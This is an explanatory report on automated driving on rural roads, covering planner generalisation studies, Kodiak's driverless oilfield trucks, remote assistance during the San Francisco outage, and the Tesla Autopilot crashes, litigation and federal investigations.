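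Standard training improved driving mainly at places that a training drive had passed. The two versions of DiffusionDrive differed by 6.9 points there and by 0.7 points elsewhere. With standard training, the networks also drew roads that no camera could see, almost as accurately as the visible ones. With the new districts, accuracy fell further for hidden road than for visible road. This matters on a country lane, where a hedge or the brow of a hill hides part of the road and a training drive is least likely to have passed.

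Poh and colleagues discuss work by Löwens and others that reached the opposite conclusion. That team removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for DrivoR in a test that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. They thought memorised locations were unlikely to explain good driving scores. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested two other planners on real recordings, both lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. The planner without cameras lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so perhaps seven or eight of the 11 points reflect what the sensors had recorded. The two teams used different planners and different kinds of scene, and Poh and colleagues do not settle whether the drop would also appear in re-rendered scenes.

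DrivoR scored 89.7 in districts it was not trained on, which gives some support to the claim that these systems generalise. But all those districts were in the same four cities, so the test only measures how well a system transfers from one city street to another. Moving to an unmarked road is a bigger change, and the benchmark has no rural roads on which to test it.

Trying a car on a few country roads would not show whether it is safe either. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* points out that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even 100 flawless rides are little evidence of safety. Good results on chosen routes or with a safety driver may not hold on other roads or without that driver. According to the article, the only adequate test is a large driverless service, such as Waymo's, which had covered 270 million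 driverless miles by July 2026.

Almost none of that kind of evidence exists for minor rural roads, and it would take a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles did no worse than the American rural rate of 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, a company would need about

3 ÷ 1.56 × 100 million ≈ 190 million miles

without a single death, and more if there were one. Less serious crashes are more frequent and would give an answer sooner, but a mile of rural Interstate would add little to the evidence for a gravel road.

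### Failures that are harder to predict

Engineers object to end-to-end driving partly because they cannot easily tell where it will fail. When a system builds a lane map first, they can see from the map that the system has mistaken a tar seam for a line. They can then search for other roads with tar seams, as the Minnesota survey in effect did. A single network may produce no intermediate result to inspect, and correcting its behaviour on one road can change its behaviour on another.

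People who test such systems share the concern. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a large carmaker which testing problems mattered most, and five of them rated 12 questions. Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5: how end-to-end designs change the way to test a vehicle, and how anyone could argue that the testing was complete. The sample was small and came from one company. Song and colleagues then searched 1,389 papers and selected 17 that addressed these questions. Sixteen were about generating difficult scenarios, and only one dealt with completeness. A scenario generator can find a case in which the car fails, but it cannot show that no others remain. If it is built around city traffic, it may never produce a washboard bend or a loose horse.

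The older designs also behaved unexpectedly. Nobody in Iowa had predicted that the shuttle would brake for a tractor's dust or fail to react to a turkey, even though Apollo was built from separate parts that engineers could inspect. The Iowa team could trace the turkey error to a missing classification, whereas the cause of an error in a single large network may be spread across millions of its internal values.

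MIT and Motional, a company that develops automated vehicles, have tried to make those values readable. Jalopnik's *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* describes a second network, trained on 130 million labelled examples, which attaches to the driving software and translates its internal state into phrases. During a road test, the car stopped near a traffic cone and the human driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the display read "approaching stopped vehicle". Without the display, the driver would have misunderstood why the car stopped and might have expected it to stop at the next cone. The translation could also be wrong, since it comes from a trained network too.

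In another test, the car repeatedly had difficulty detecting cyclists. The driver noticed the pattern and adjusted the car's speed and course before the situation became dangerous. But this test driver was watching for problems, and the failure happened often enough to learn from. A motorist whose car has handled every road for months may first encounter a particular failure on an unlit bend.

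## Driverless trucks on unmarked oilfield roads in Texas

The closest thing to a large driverless service on unmarked rural roads is in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in West Texas and eastern New Mexico. Atlas Energy Solutions hauls sand there in trucks with nobody on board. Drillers pump the sand into wells to hold open cracks in the rock. A 42-mile conveyor carries it part of the way to the wells, and the trucks take it the rest. Kodiak AI, a Californian company called Kodiak Robotics until 2025, supplies the automated driving system.

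The first driverless delivery, in 2024, covered 21 miles from an Atlas depot to a well, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak and Atlas Energy Solutions Ink Autonomous Truck Deal*. Atlas had two driverless trucks in January 2025 and 28 by the end of March 2026, and plans to have 100 by mid-2027. Nearly all the published details come from Kodiak, Atlas and their suppliers, who have a commercial interest in the service looking good.

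### The roads

According to Truck News, Lauren Harper, Kodiak's chief of staff, said at a webinar in June 2026 that the roads have no lane lines and change too often for anyone to keep a detailed map of them. She described narrow two-way roads where large trucks pass within inches of each other. Many have a ditch where a highway would have a shoulder. The trucks also encounter cows and people, including the occasional cowboy.

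Trucking Dive calls these roads a "private, leased road network". Harper disputes that they are a closed course, saying anyone could rent a car and drive on them. Both descriptions can be true, because private roads don't always have gates. Still, most people on a road to oil wells are probably there for work. Atlas and Kodiak expect to reach public roads in early 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Atlas grows Kodiak driverless truck fleet to 100 rigs*.

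The trucks probably drive slowly because the roads are narrow and their surface shifts, although Truck News gives no speeds. Two trucks approaching each other at 20 mph each get 18 metres closer every second, half the rate for two vehicles at 40 mph. Kodiak's trucks must have met far more oncoming vehicles than the Iowa shuttle, which met two on gravel, so their record is better evidence on sharing a narrow road. But if the trucks were driving slowly, they also had more time to react.

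### How the trucks find their way

Kodiak AI's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors for 2025, outlines the system. A pod on each side mirror holds cameras, radars and lidars with overlapping views. Several neural networks process the data in parallel. The system repeats the cycle from sensing to steering ten times a second, so a truck at 20 mph would move about 0.9 m per cycle.

Kodiak AI says that its software, which drives without a detailed map, still uses "limited pre-existing information". Andreas Wendel, the company's chief technology officer, explains in ASME's *Q&A* that Kodiak built its own lighter map of the southern United States, which it can update quickly. MapLite similarly used a coarse map to choose the route and sensors to find the road. Kodiak does not explain in the filing how its networks distinguish a dirt road from the ground beside it, or how often they get it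 wrong.

The training data probably helps a great deal. All of it comes from vehicles running Kodiak's system, including the trucks that Atlas owns, so the networks are trained on the roads where they will later drive. This keeps the training-data gap small in the oilfield, but it also means that good results there are weak evidence of how the system would perform on unfamiliar roads. Poh and colleagues raised the same doubt about planners tested on streets they had been trained on.

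Kodiak has also added a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text together, to recognise rare hazards. The company says the model can generally identify dust devils, flooded roads and burning cars, but gives no error rates. If that is right, the model deals with a problem the Iowa shuttle had when it braked for a tractor's dust.

### What happens when something breaks

The trucks have backup steering, braking, power and computing, so one failed part does not leave them out of control. Roush, a vehicle engineering company, fits the backup steering, brakes and power after the customer buys an ordinary tractor unit. A separate computer can operate the truck independently of the main driving software.

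Kodiak Robotics' system checks more than 1,000 safety-critical processes and components in the truck and the software ten times a second. If one falls outside its limits, the truck pulls over and stops. The company's *First Responder Interaction Plan* says that the truck does the same if it leaves its operational design domain. It then waits for instructions from Kodiak's Command Center, which can help remotely or send someone out. Amber beacons on the sensor pods flash to warn other drivers.

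This is a clear improvement on the Iowa shuttle, whose receiver reported a growing position error on Drive 73 while the automation kept steering. But such checks work best for faults that the engineers thought to measure, such as a dead sensor or low brake pressure. The network can still misread an image from a working camera, and the truck may then steer off the road while every component is within its limits.

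Stopping clear of traffic is also harder on these roads than on a highway. Where there is no shoulder, a truck that pulls over may still block half of a narrow road. At low speeds the next driver should have time to stop. Using the earlier braking figures, a car on loose stone needs about 14 m to stop from 20 mph and 88 m from 55 mph. A loaded truck needs more distance at either speed, and Atlas now runs some with three trailers, weighing more than 135 tons in total.

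### Loads, miles and incidents

By the end of March 2026, the trucks had delivered about 7,000 loads over 15 routes, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin*. On 20 July they delivered 176 loads, a record for one day. FreightWaves attributes 23,500 driverless hours to the first quarter of 2026, but this is probably the total since the service began. That total would average 3.4 hours per load, which roughly fits the record day, when 28 trucks working round the clock would each have averaged one load every 3.8 hours. Kodiak AI had counted 10,700 hours by the end of 2025.

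These figures suggest that the trucks drove roughly 294,000 miles, if every load travelled 21 miles, as the first one did, and each truck returned empty. If they had moved at 20 mph for all 23,500 hours, the total would be 470,000 miles. To show that it matched the American rural death rate, a company would need to drive 190 million miles without a death, about 400 times even the higher estimate. The service has shown that the trucks can do the job, but it has not run long enough to measure how often they would kill someone.

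*Going Robo* (2026), in Permian Basin Oil and Gas Magazine, gives the only count of incidents, about three. James Beauchamp, president of a regional transport group, attributes all of them to human drivers. The article does not define an incident, and its count may include trucks from Aurora, a competitor. It also reports over 9,000 trips for one vehicle and almost 11,000 for another. Those numbers cannot be right for Atlas's trucks, since the whole fleet had delivered only 7,000 loads.

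Federal data may omit crashes on private lease roads. In 2021, NHTSA ordered Kodiak and other companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but the order may not extend to those roads. FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* reports that the agency's stated purpose was to find safety problems "on public roads".

### What the truck asks a person

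Remote assistance helps when the software cannot resolve a situation alone. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak AI and Verizon Team Up for Autonomous Truck Connectivity* (2025), Wendel gives the example of a truck that needs to be told which dock should receive its load. The truck sends camera pictures and sensor data over Verizon's 4G and 5G networks, and a person at a remote station reviews them and sends back guidance. The same networks carry software updates and messages to the Command Center.

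Kodiak's remote staff hold commercial driving licences and sit at stations with a steering wheel and pedals. Their role goes beyond giving advice and comes close to remote driving, although the truck's own safety software stays active. Verizon says Kodiak uses this arrangement only in "certain low-speed and clearly-defined scenarios".

Delay is the main reason for the low speed. Suppose that a picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the remote station and a command takes another 0.2 seconds to return. A truck at 5 mph moves 0.9 m in that time, and one at 55 mph moves nearly 10 m. If the signal drops out for two seconds, the distances become 4.5 m and 49 m. With a question about a dock, a slow link only makes the wait longer, because the truck can stand still until the answer arrives.

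The truck must therefore handle anything urgent by itself. Wendel told ASME that the onboard computer makes all the decisions and that the trucks can run without a connection. According to MarketBeat, Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, says that they operate without continuous remote monitoring. In a news release quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, he also says that the business needs highly reliable communications with little delay. Both statements can be true because a truck can drive without a signal, but the service around it cannot run for long without one. The table shows how losing the signal would probably affect each function.

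| Function | Who or what performs it | Effect of a lost signal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the road, steering, braking | Truck | None |
| Detecting a fault and pulling over | Truck | None |
| Choosing a dock or resolving an unusual situation | Remote person | Truck waits |
| Allowing the truck to restart after a safety stop | Command Center | Truck stays where it is |
| Calling the police after a crash | Command Center, alerted by the truck | Nobody calls until someone finds the truck |

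The case in the last row is the most worrying on an empty road. A human driver who survives a crash can flag down a passing car or walk until a phone works. Under Kodiak's plan, police and fire crews would telephone the Command Center, so they would need a signal too.

### How much coverage is enough

Verizon promises low delay "over long distances in remote environments", but Heavy Duty Trucking's article on the deal gives no coverage figure for the oilfield. A national percentage would not show how well the oilfield is covered, because mobile companies often count the share of people who have a signal at home, and hardly anyone lives along a lease road.

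A percentage of road length doesn't show where the gaps in coverage are. If 95% of a 21-mile route has a signal, the rest could be a single gap of about a mile. A truck at 20 mph crosses it in a little over three minutes and needs no help unless something goes wrong there. A fleet that repeats the same 15 routes can measure every gap and station staff nearby, which someone driving to a farm for the first time can't do.

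Satellites could cover some of the gaps. Kodiak AI lists satellite data feeds among the services it relies on, but doesn't name a provider or say whether the feeds carry messages or positioning data. Tesla plans to build a Starlink internet terminal into its Cybercab robotaxi, with download speeds of up to 375 megabits a second, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla confirms Cybercab as first vehicle with built-in Starlink internet*. Like a positioning receiver, such a terminal should work well in the West Texas desert but less well in the wooded hills around Athens, Ohio.

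### When every vehicle asks at once

Remote assistance can also fail when too many vehicles need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also request confirmation from a remote person that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

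The city's account is harsher, with SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reporting that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it had for each car.

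Suppose that 20 staff each answer one request every 30 seconds, or 40 requests a minute. If 20 cars a minute request help, half the staff are free at any moment and nobody waits long. If 400 cars request help at once, the last one waits ten minutes and blocks the cars behind it, some of which may also be driverless. Stanford CIS points out that robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, and that staff who treat each car separately may not free them in the right order.

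The loss of mobile service may have made the queue worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, Waymo's staff receive live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect. Sending all of this takes bandwidth, and staff cannot answer safely without the images, even when the answer is just "yes".

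Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, who directs a university research centre, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should control how companies use remote operation. Koopman's distinction between software and operations is useful only up to a point, because Waymo chose a design in which cars requested permission at dark signals, so the software determined how many people the company would need in a power cut.

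Much of this would be different on rural roads, which have few traffic lights to fail and too few driverless cars to jam a junction. Adding control-room staff can address a staff shortage, but it doesn't help a car that has no signal to contact them.

Many driverless vehicles could also need help at once in rural areas, as they did in San Francisco. A storm can cover road markings, bring down trees and cut power to mobile masts in one night. Every driverless vehicle in the district might then stop for the same reason, and staff retrieving 63 cars across a county would have to travel much farther than in San Francisco. Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about power outages so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively, but this would fail if the message could not reach them. Rural vehicles need rules for these conditions stored on board before they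 set out.

### From sand trucks to private cars

Atlas's trucks show that an automated vehicle can drive without painted lines or a detailed map. A private car may not be able to do the same on every country road, because four things that probably help the trucks would be missing.

The first is a short list of routes. Kodiak's plan for first responders limits the trucks to predetermined routes that the company has already tested. Its staff can learn where a road floods or which crest hides oncoming traffic, as the Iowa team did over 80 drives. A private car might need to handle thousands of roads that its maker has never driven, and good performance on 15 roads would be weak evidence of how it would perform on the others.

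Kodiak also supports the trucks from an 18,000-square-foot base in Odessa, Texas, and designed the sensor pods so a technician can replace one in less time than it takes to change a tyre. Private car owners, by contrast, sometimes drive for months with a cracked windscreen or a muddy camera. A car could disable automated driving until somebody cleaned the lens, but its owner might then be stuck at the end of a farm track.

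Speed may be the largest difference, if the trucks are as slow as their roads suggest. A system that is safe at 20 mph could be quite unsafe at 55, because it has to detect hazards about six times as far ahead just to stop on loose stone. Kodiak's first-responder plan covers highways at up to 75 mph, and the company intended to begin driverless highway trips by the end of 2026, after extending its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the trucks are safe enough. *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 1 December 2026) still described the company as close to starting those trips. Successful trips would be good evidence that the trucks can drive safely at speed, but not that they can do so on unmarked roads, because highways usually have lines and shoulders.

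The fourth difference is public traffic. Harper concedes that the lease roads have no "kids and strollers". An ordinary lane has both, along with cyclists, horse riders and drivers who have never met a driverless vehicle. It also has winter weather, and Kodiak's plan covers moderate rain and light fog but not snow. In *Driverless 18‑wheelers are on a few highways*, Roberts (2026), an engineer who studies transport safety, lists variable weather and road conditions among the problems truck makers still have to solve.

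Hauling sand also makes economic sense for driverless trucks. Going Robo puts the cost of a truck at about $400,000 and of its driver at $125,000 a year, and Beauchamp says a driverless truck can work up to 18 hours a day, compared with about ten for a person. Those savings can pay for duplicate brakes, a control room and a repair base. Even so, Kodiak earned only $1.8 million from Atlas in 2025 and made a large loss overall. Automating a family car saves no wages, and the car is parked for most of the day, so its owner would have to pay for the same support just for convenience.

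Most carmakers rely on a much cheaper backup, the owner who is already sitting in the car.

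## Drivers relying on Tesla's systems, from two Florida crashes to 2026

Tesla's Autopilot is partial automation, so the driver must keep watching the road. Tesla has relied on drivers to do this for about a decade. In 2016 and 2019, two drivers using Autopilot on rural roads in Florida stopped watching, and someone died in each crash. Federal investigators and a court have published detailed records of what the cars and drivers did.

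Autopilot could steer only where it detected lane markings, so both roads must have had lines good enough for it to follow, and missing paint does not explain either crash. The hazards were a lorry crossing the road in the first crash and the end of the road in the second, neither of which a lane camera is meant to detect.

### A lorry across the highway near Williston

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US-27A, a rural highway with two lanes each way and a median about 60 feet wide. An oncoming lorry turned left across its path towards a side road. The car was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. It passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. These details come from *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

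The weather was clear and the road was dry. The lorry driver should have given way, and the police cited him for failing to. But the car's driver also had time to act. The two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet (345 m), which the car covered in 10.4 seconds. If he had braked at 7 m/s² after a delay of 1.5 seconds, he would have needed

1.5 × 33.1 + 33.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 128 m

to stop. He had less than the full 10.4 seconds, because a witness saw the car come over the crest before the lorry began to turn. Still, he neither braked nor steered.

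Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. His last input, nearly two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. Investigators found no sign that he was tired, drunk or using a phone, although damage to the phone and a laptop left some doubt. They could not determine why he was not paying attention.

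The car did not react either. Its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and nothing in its records indicates that it identified the lorry. None of the companies that NHTSA contacted had designed emergency braking to respond to crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. This limitation hardly matters on a motorway, where traffic joins from slip roads, but on US-27A a vehicle could cross from any side road or driveway.

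Tesla had warned owners about this kind of road, but not very clearly. In one passage of the manual, it said the automatic steering was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads". In another, it specified roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, which would rule out US-27A. Christopher Hart, a board member, pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway, so an owner who had read the first passage could reasonably have thought it qualified. He also doubted that many owners read the manual.

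The software enforced neither version. A driver could switch on Autopilot wherever it detected lane markings, and the type of road affected only the top speed. Earlier in the trip, on a two-lane road without a divider, the system allowed 5 mph over the limit. It classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed 90 mph. Lorries can still cross a divided road at junctions, even though the median prevents head-on crashes.

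### Minutes between warnings

Autopilot checked the driver's attention only by measuring the turning force of hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one, and finally stopped the car in its lane. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes. At 45 mph or below, it appeared only when the car was going round a fairly sharp bend.

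The Williston driver received seven messages, six of which progressed to the first chime. He never reached the second chime because touching the wheel reset the sequence. At one point he went nearly six minutes without a detected touch, long enough for a car at 74 mph to travel about seven miles.

The NTSB concluded that steering force was a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. It also criticised the long intervals before a warning. An international regulation due in 2018 would require a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

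Tesla shortened the warning intervals in September 2016. Above 45 mph on preferred roads, the first warning now came after three minutes behind another vehicle, or two minutes on an open road. A car at 74 mph still travels 2.5 miles in two minutes, compared with 0.3 miles under the 15-second rule. After three warnings the automatic steering switched off for an hour, but the driver could easily get around this by restarting the car.

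### The end of the road near Key Largo

The Miami Herald reported that George McGee was driving his Model S from Boca Raton to a gated community in the Florida Keys at about 9:15 p.m. on 25 April 2019. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the road he was on as a two-lane rural road with unpaved shoulders, several curves and almost no lighting. The order sets out the facts before trial and notes where the two sides disagreed.

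The road ended at a T-junction that was not badly signed. CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025) lists a stop sign and a flashing red light there, with four large red reflectors and a yellow two-way arrow sign on the far side. McGee agreed that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

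Autopilot limited its cruising speed to 45 mph because the car was not on a highway or limited-access road. McGee drove at 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit but left the automatic steering on. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

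The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car sounded no alert and did not brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual message that McGee was in no position to see. The car was then travelling at 62 mph about 46 m from the Tahoe, and it needed 55 m to stop even with immediate hard braking. If the braking had begun one second later, the car would still have hit the Tahoe at about 51 mph.

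McGee understood that Autopilot would not stop for signs or lights, but he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car's emergency braking could work at up to 90 mph, but the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it. One of the plaintiffs' experts declined to say that it should have activated.

In the about three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again, so a penalty much like the one Tesla had introduced after Williston delayed him by a few seconds. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another.

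Tesla's manual for this car contained the same advice about highways, and the system again let drivers ignore it on a two-lane county road. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash similar to Williston's that happened near Delray Beach, Florida, eight weeks before Key Largo. Another Tesla under partial automation drove beneath a crossing lorry and lost its roof.

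### Misuse or design

Tesla argues that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for it, and that McGee was looking at the floor. In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and compared it to the many others that mobile phones have caused. McGee's statements support Tesla's argument. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and was not looking, and he later testified that he knew it was his job to see a stop sign.

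The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, acknowledged that McGee was negligent, Michigan Public (2025) reported. He argued that Tesla was also at fault because it let people use the system on smaller roads and did not switch it off as soon as they showed signs of distraction.

The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of an operational design domain. The plaintiffs treated it as a limit that the car should enforce. Tesla replied that at Level 2 the driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on. That is consistent with SAE's definition of the level, but it leaves the decision to the person least likely to know the system's weaknesses. An owner who has seen the car steer well all afternoon may not know, as an engineer would, that the software cannot detect crossing traffic.

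The evidence on whether Autopilot made McGee look away is inconclusive. The plaintiffs' expert Missy Cummings thought he had become complacent because he trusted the car to compensate for him. She conceded that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and that saying otherwise would be speculative. Other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But a driver who has to steer at 62 mph on a dark, curving road can only glance at the floor. Autopilot probably did not make him drop the phone, but it allowed him to keep searching for it without leaving the lane.

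His testimony also suggests that clearer advertising would not have been enough. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. McGee, however, knew that his car was not self-driving. He relied on it anyway because he overestimated what it would do in an emergency.

Several design changes could have prevented the crash. Disabling Autopilot on county roads would have forced McGee to steer. A lockout lasting days would have stopped him from using the system after the first few of his 23 strikeouts. An alarm for the stop sign the car had already detected might have made him look up, whatever the reason for his inattention. But such an alarm would also sound at thousands of junctions where attentive drivers were about to brake.

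A lockout by road type could block continuous steering on county roads but keep emergency corrections for drifting cars, including those drifting towards an empty verge. These corrections matter for rural safety because roadway departures cause most rural deaths, and switching off a system that keeps cars in their lanes could add to those deaths. NTSB describes a separate Tesla function that steers a drifting car back when there is a vehicle in the next lane, but it is off while Autopilot's steering is on. With only emergency corrections, the driver would still have to steer and would get help only after making a mistake.

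### Recommendations, findings and a recall

Two federal bodies examined the Williston crash and came to different conclusions. NHTSA's inquiry, which covered 43,781 Teslas, tested whether the systems performed as designed. It found that they did and closed in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The investigation board examined whether the design was safe with real drivers. It named the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's "overreliance on vehicle automation" as the probable cause, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stay inattentive for a long time and use the system against Tesla's guidance.

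In September 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to do two things:

1. build in safeguards that limit each system to the conditions it was designed for;
2. find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged, and alert drivers who are not.

The board also recommended that NHTSA develop a method to verify that carmakers had followed the first recommendation. None of this was binding, because the board can only recommend. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida notes that Tesla did not respond. In the lawsuit, Tesla argued that NHTSA had rejected the recommendations anyway, citing a letter from June 2020.

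NHTSA's view had changed by the time of the recall. In findings quoted in the court's order, it concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". It described a mismatch between weak checks on the driver and a system that was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving, which together encouraged confidence. It also thought the name "Autopilot" led people to expect too much, and noted that other carmakers tended to use words such as "assist".

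Tesla responded with a voluntary recall in 2023. Cummings thought the remedy would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot and so prevented the Key Largo crash. That would at least partly answer the second recommendation. The recall did not address the first, and drivers could still use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy. These crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the risk, but it is impossible to tell from them whether the risk fell without knowing how many miles those cars had driven.

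### The 2025 verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash and McGee, who had already settled a separate claim, 67%. The jury put the compensation at $129 million. DW reports that Tesla's share was $43 million and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

The jury held the driver, McGee, mostly to blame, but also found that a manufacturer can share responsibility for misuse it could have foreseen. The verdict concerned one crash, and the evidence included McGee's 23 recorded strikeouts, a history few drivers will have.

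Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could stifle new products, according to *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026). A manufacturers' association objects to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports. As a fallback, the attorneys general of the same three states want the court to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Tesla owes $43 million in compensation, so the cap would limit punitive damages to $129 million and cut the total to about $172 million.

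The victims' side answered in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

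Both arguments about innovation are predictions, and neither is specific to rural roads, but the ruling could still affect those roads directly. If the verdict stands, a carmaker that leaves its system available on unsuitable roads can expect to pay damages when a driver misuses it there. Carmakers would then have a stronger financial reason than in 2017 to block the system on certain types of road.

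### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Drivers may use Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on almost any road. It plans a path using traffic signs and signals, other vehicles, pedestrians and the road itself, according to an NHTSA passage quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. A car running it should stop at a T-junction like the one near Key Largo. The system is still only partial automation, so the driver must watch the road, just as McGee had to.

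Better handling of stop signs makes the driver's job harder in one respect. The 2019 Autopilot ignored every stop sign, so anyone who used it on a country road soon learned to brake. A driver whose system has stopped correctly at 500 junctions has had no practice at intervening and has little reason to expect a failure at the next one, and drivers tend to pay less attention with that kind of use.

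Driver monitoring has improved. Tesla's newer cars have a cabin camera above the windscreen mirror that checks whether the driver is looking at the road. The accident investigators preferred this kind of monitoring to steering sensors in 2017, when Cadillac was about to introduce an infrared camera that tracked the driver's head. A camera should detect a driver bending down to the floor, but it cannot tell whether a driver facing forwards has noticed a lorry.

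The delay before the monitor reacts also matters more on a rural road. A car at 55 mph travels 123 m in five seconds. A motorway seldom changes much in that distance, but a county road may have a bend, a farm entrance and an oncoming tractor.

### Fog, dust and low sun

The most advanced American investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, after a Tesla using the system struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

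Since 2021 Tesla's system has relied on cameras without radar. Glare, fog and dust can obscure a camera's view, so the software is supposed to detect when this happens and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the software after the pedestrian's death, but further analysis indicated that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

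All three conditions are common on rural roads. Cars on gravel drive through dust raised by the vehicle in front, and there are few buildings to block a low sun. The Iowa shuttle had the opposite problem and braked when there was only dust ahead. That is a nuisance on an empty farm road, but it is less dangerous than driving at full speed into dust that hides a tractor, which could be fatal.

The warning also has to come early to be useful. A car at 55 mph covers 50 m in about two seconds. If fog keeps its cameras from detecting a stopped vehicle until the car is 50 m away, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 13 m left for braking. The car must therefore slow down when visibility drops, before it detects an obstacle.

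In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites the American site Electrek, reports that one concerned an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". The agency also asked about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A silent yellow message would be a weak warning for a driver who has stopped watching the screen. Tesla had until 12 August to respond or face fines of up to $27,874 a day.

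Jalopnik argues that radar would have detected what the cameras missed, and radar works much better than a camera in fog and dust. But the car at Williston had both and still drove under a lorry in clear daylight. Its emergency braking required both sensors to agree before it would stop for an object it could not classify. Restoring radar would help only if the software could act on it when the camera detects nothing, which would cause some false alarms.

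### Junctions, level crossings and Europe

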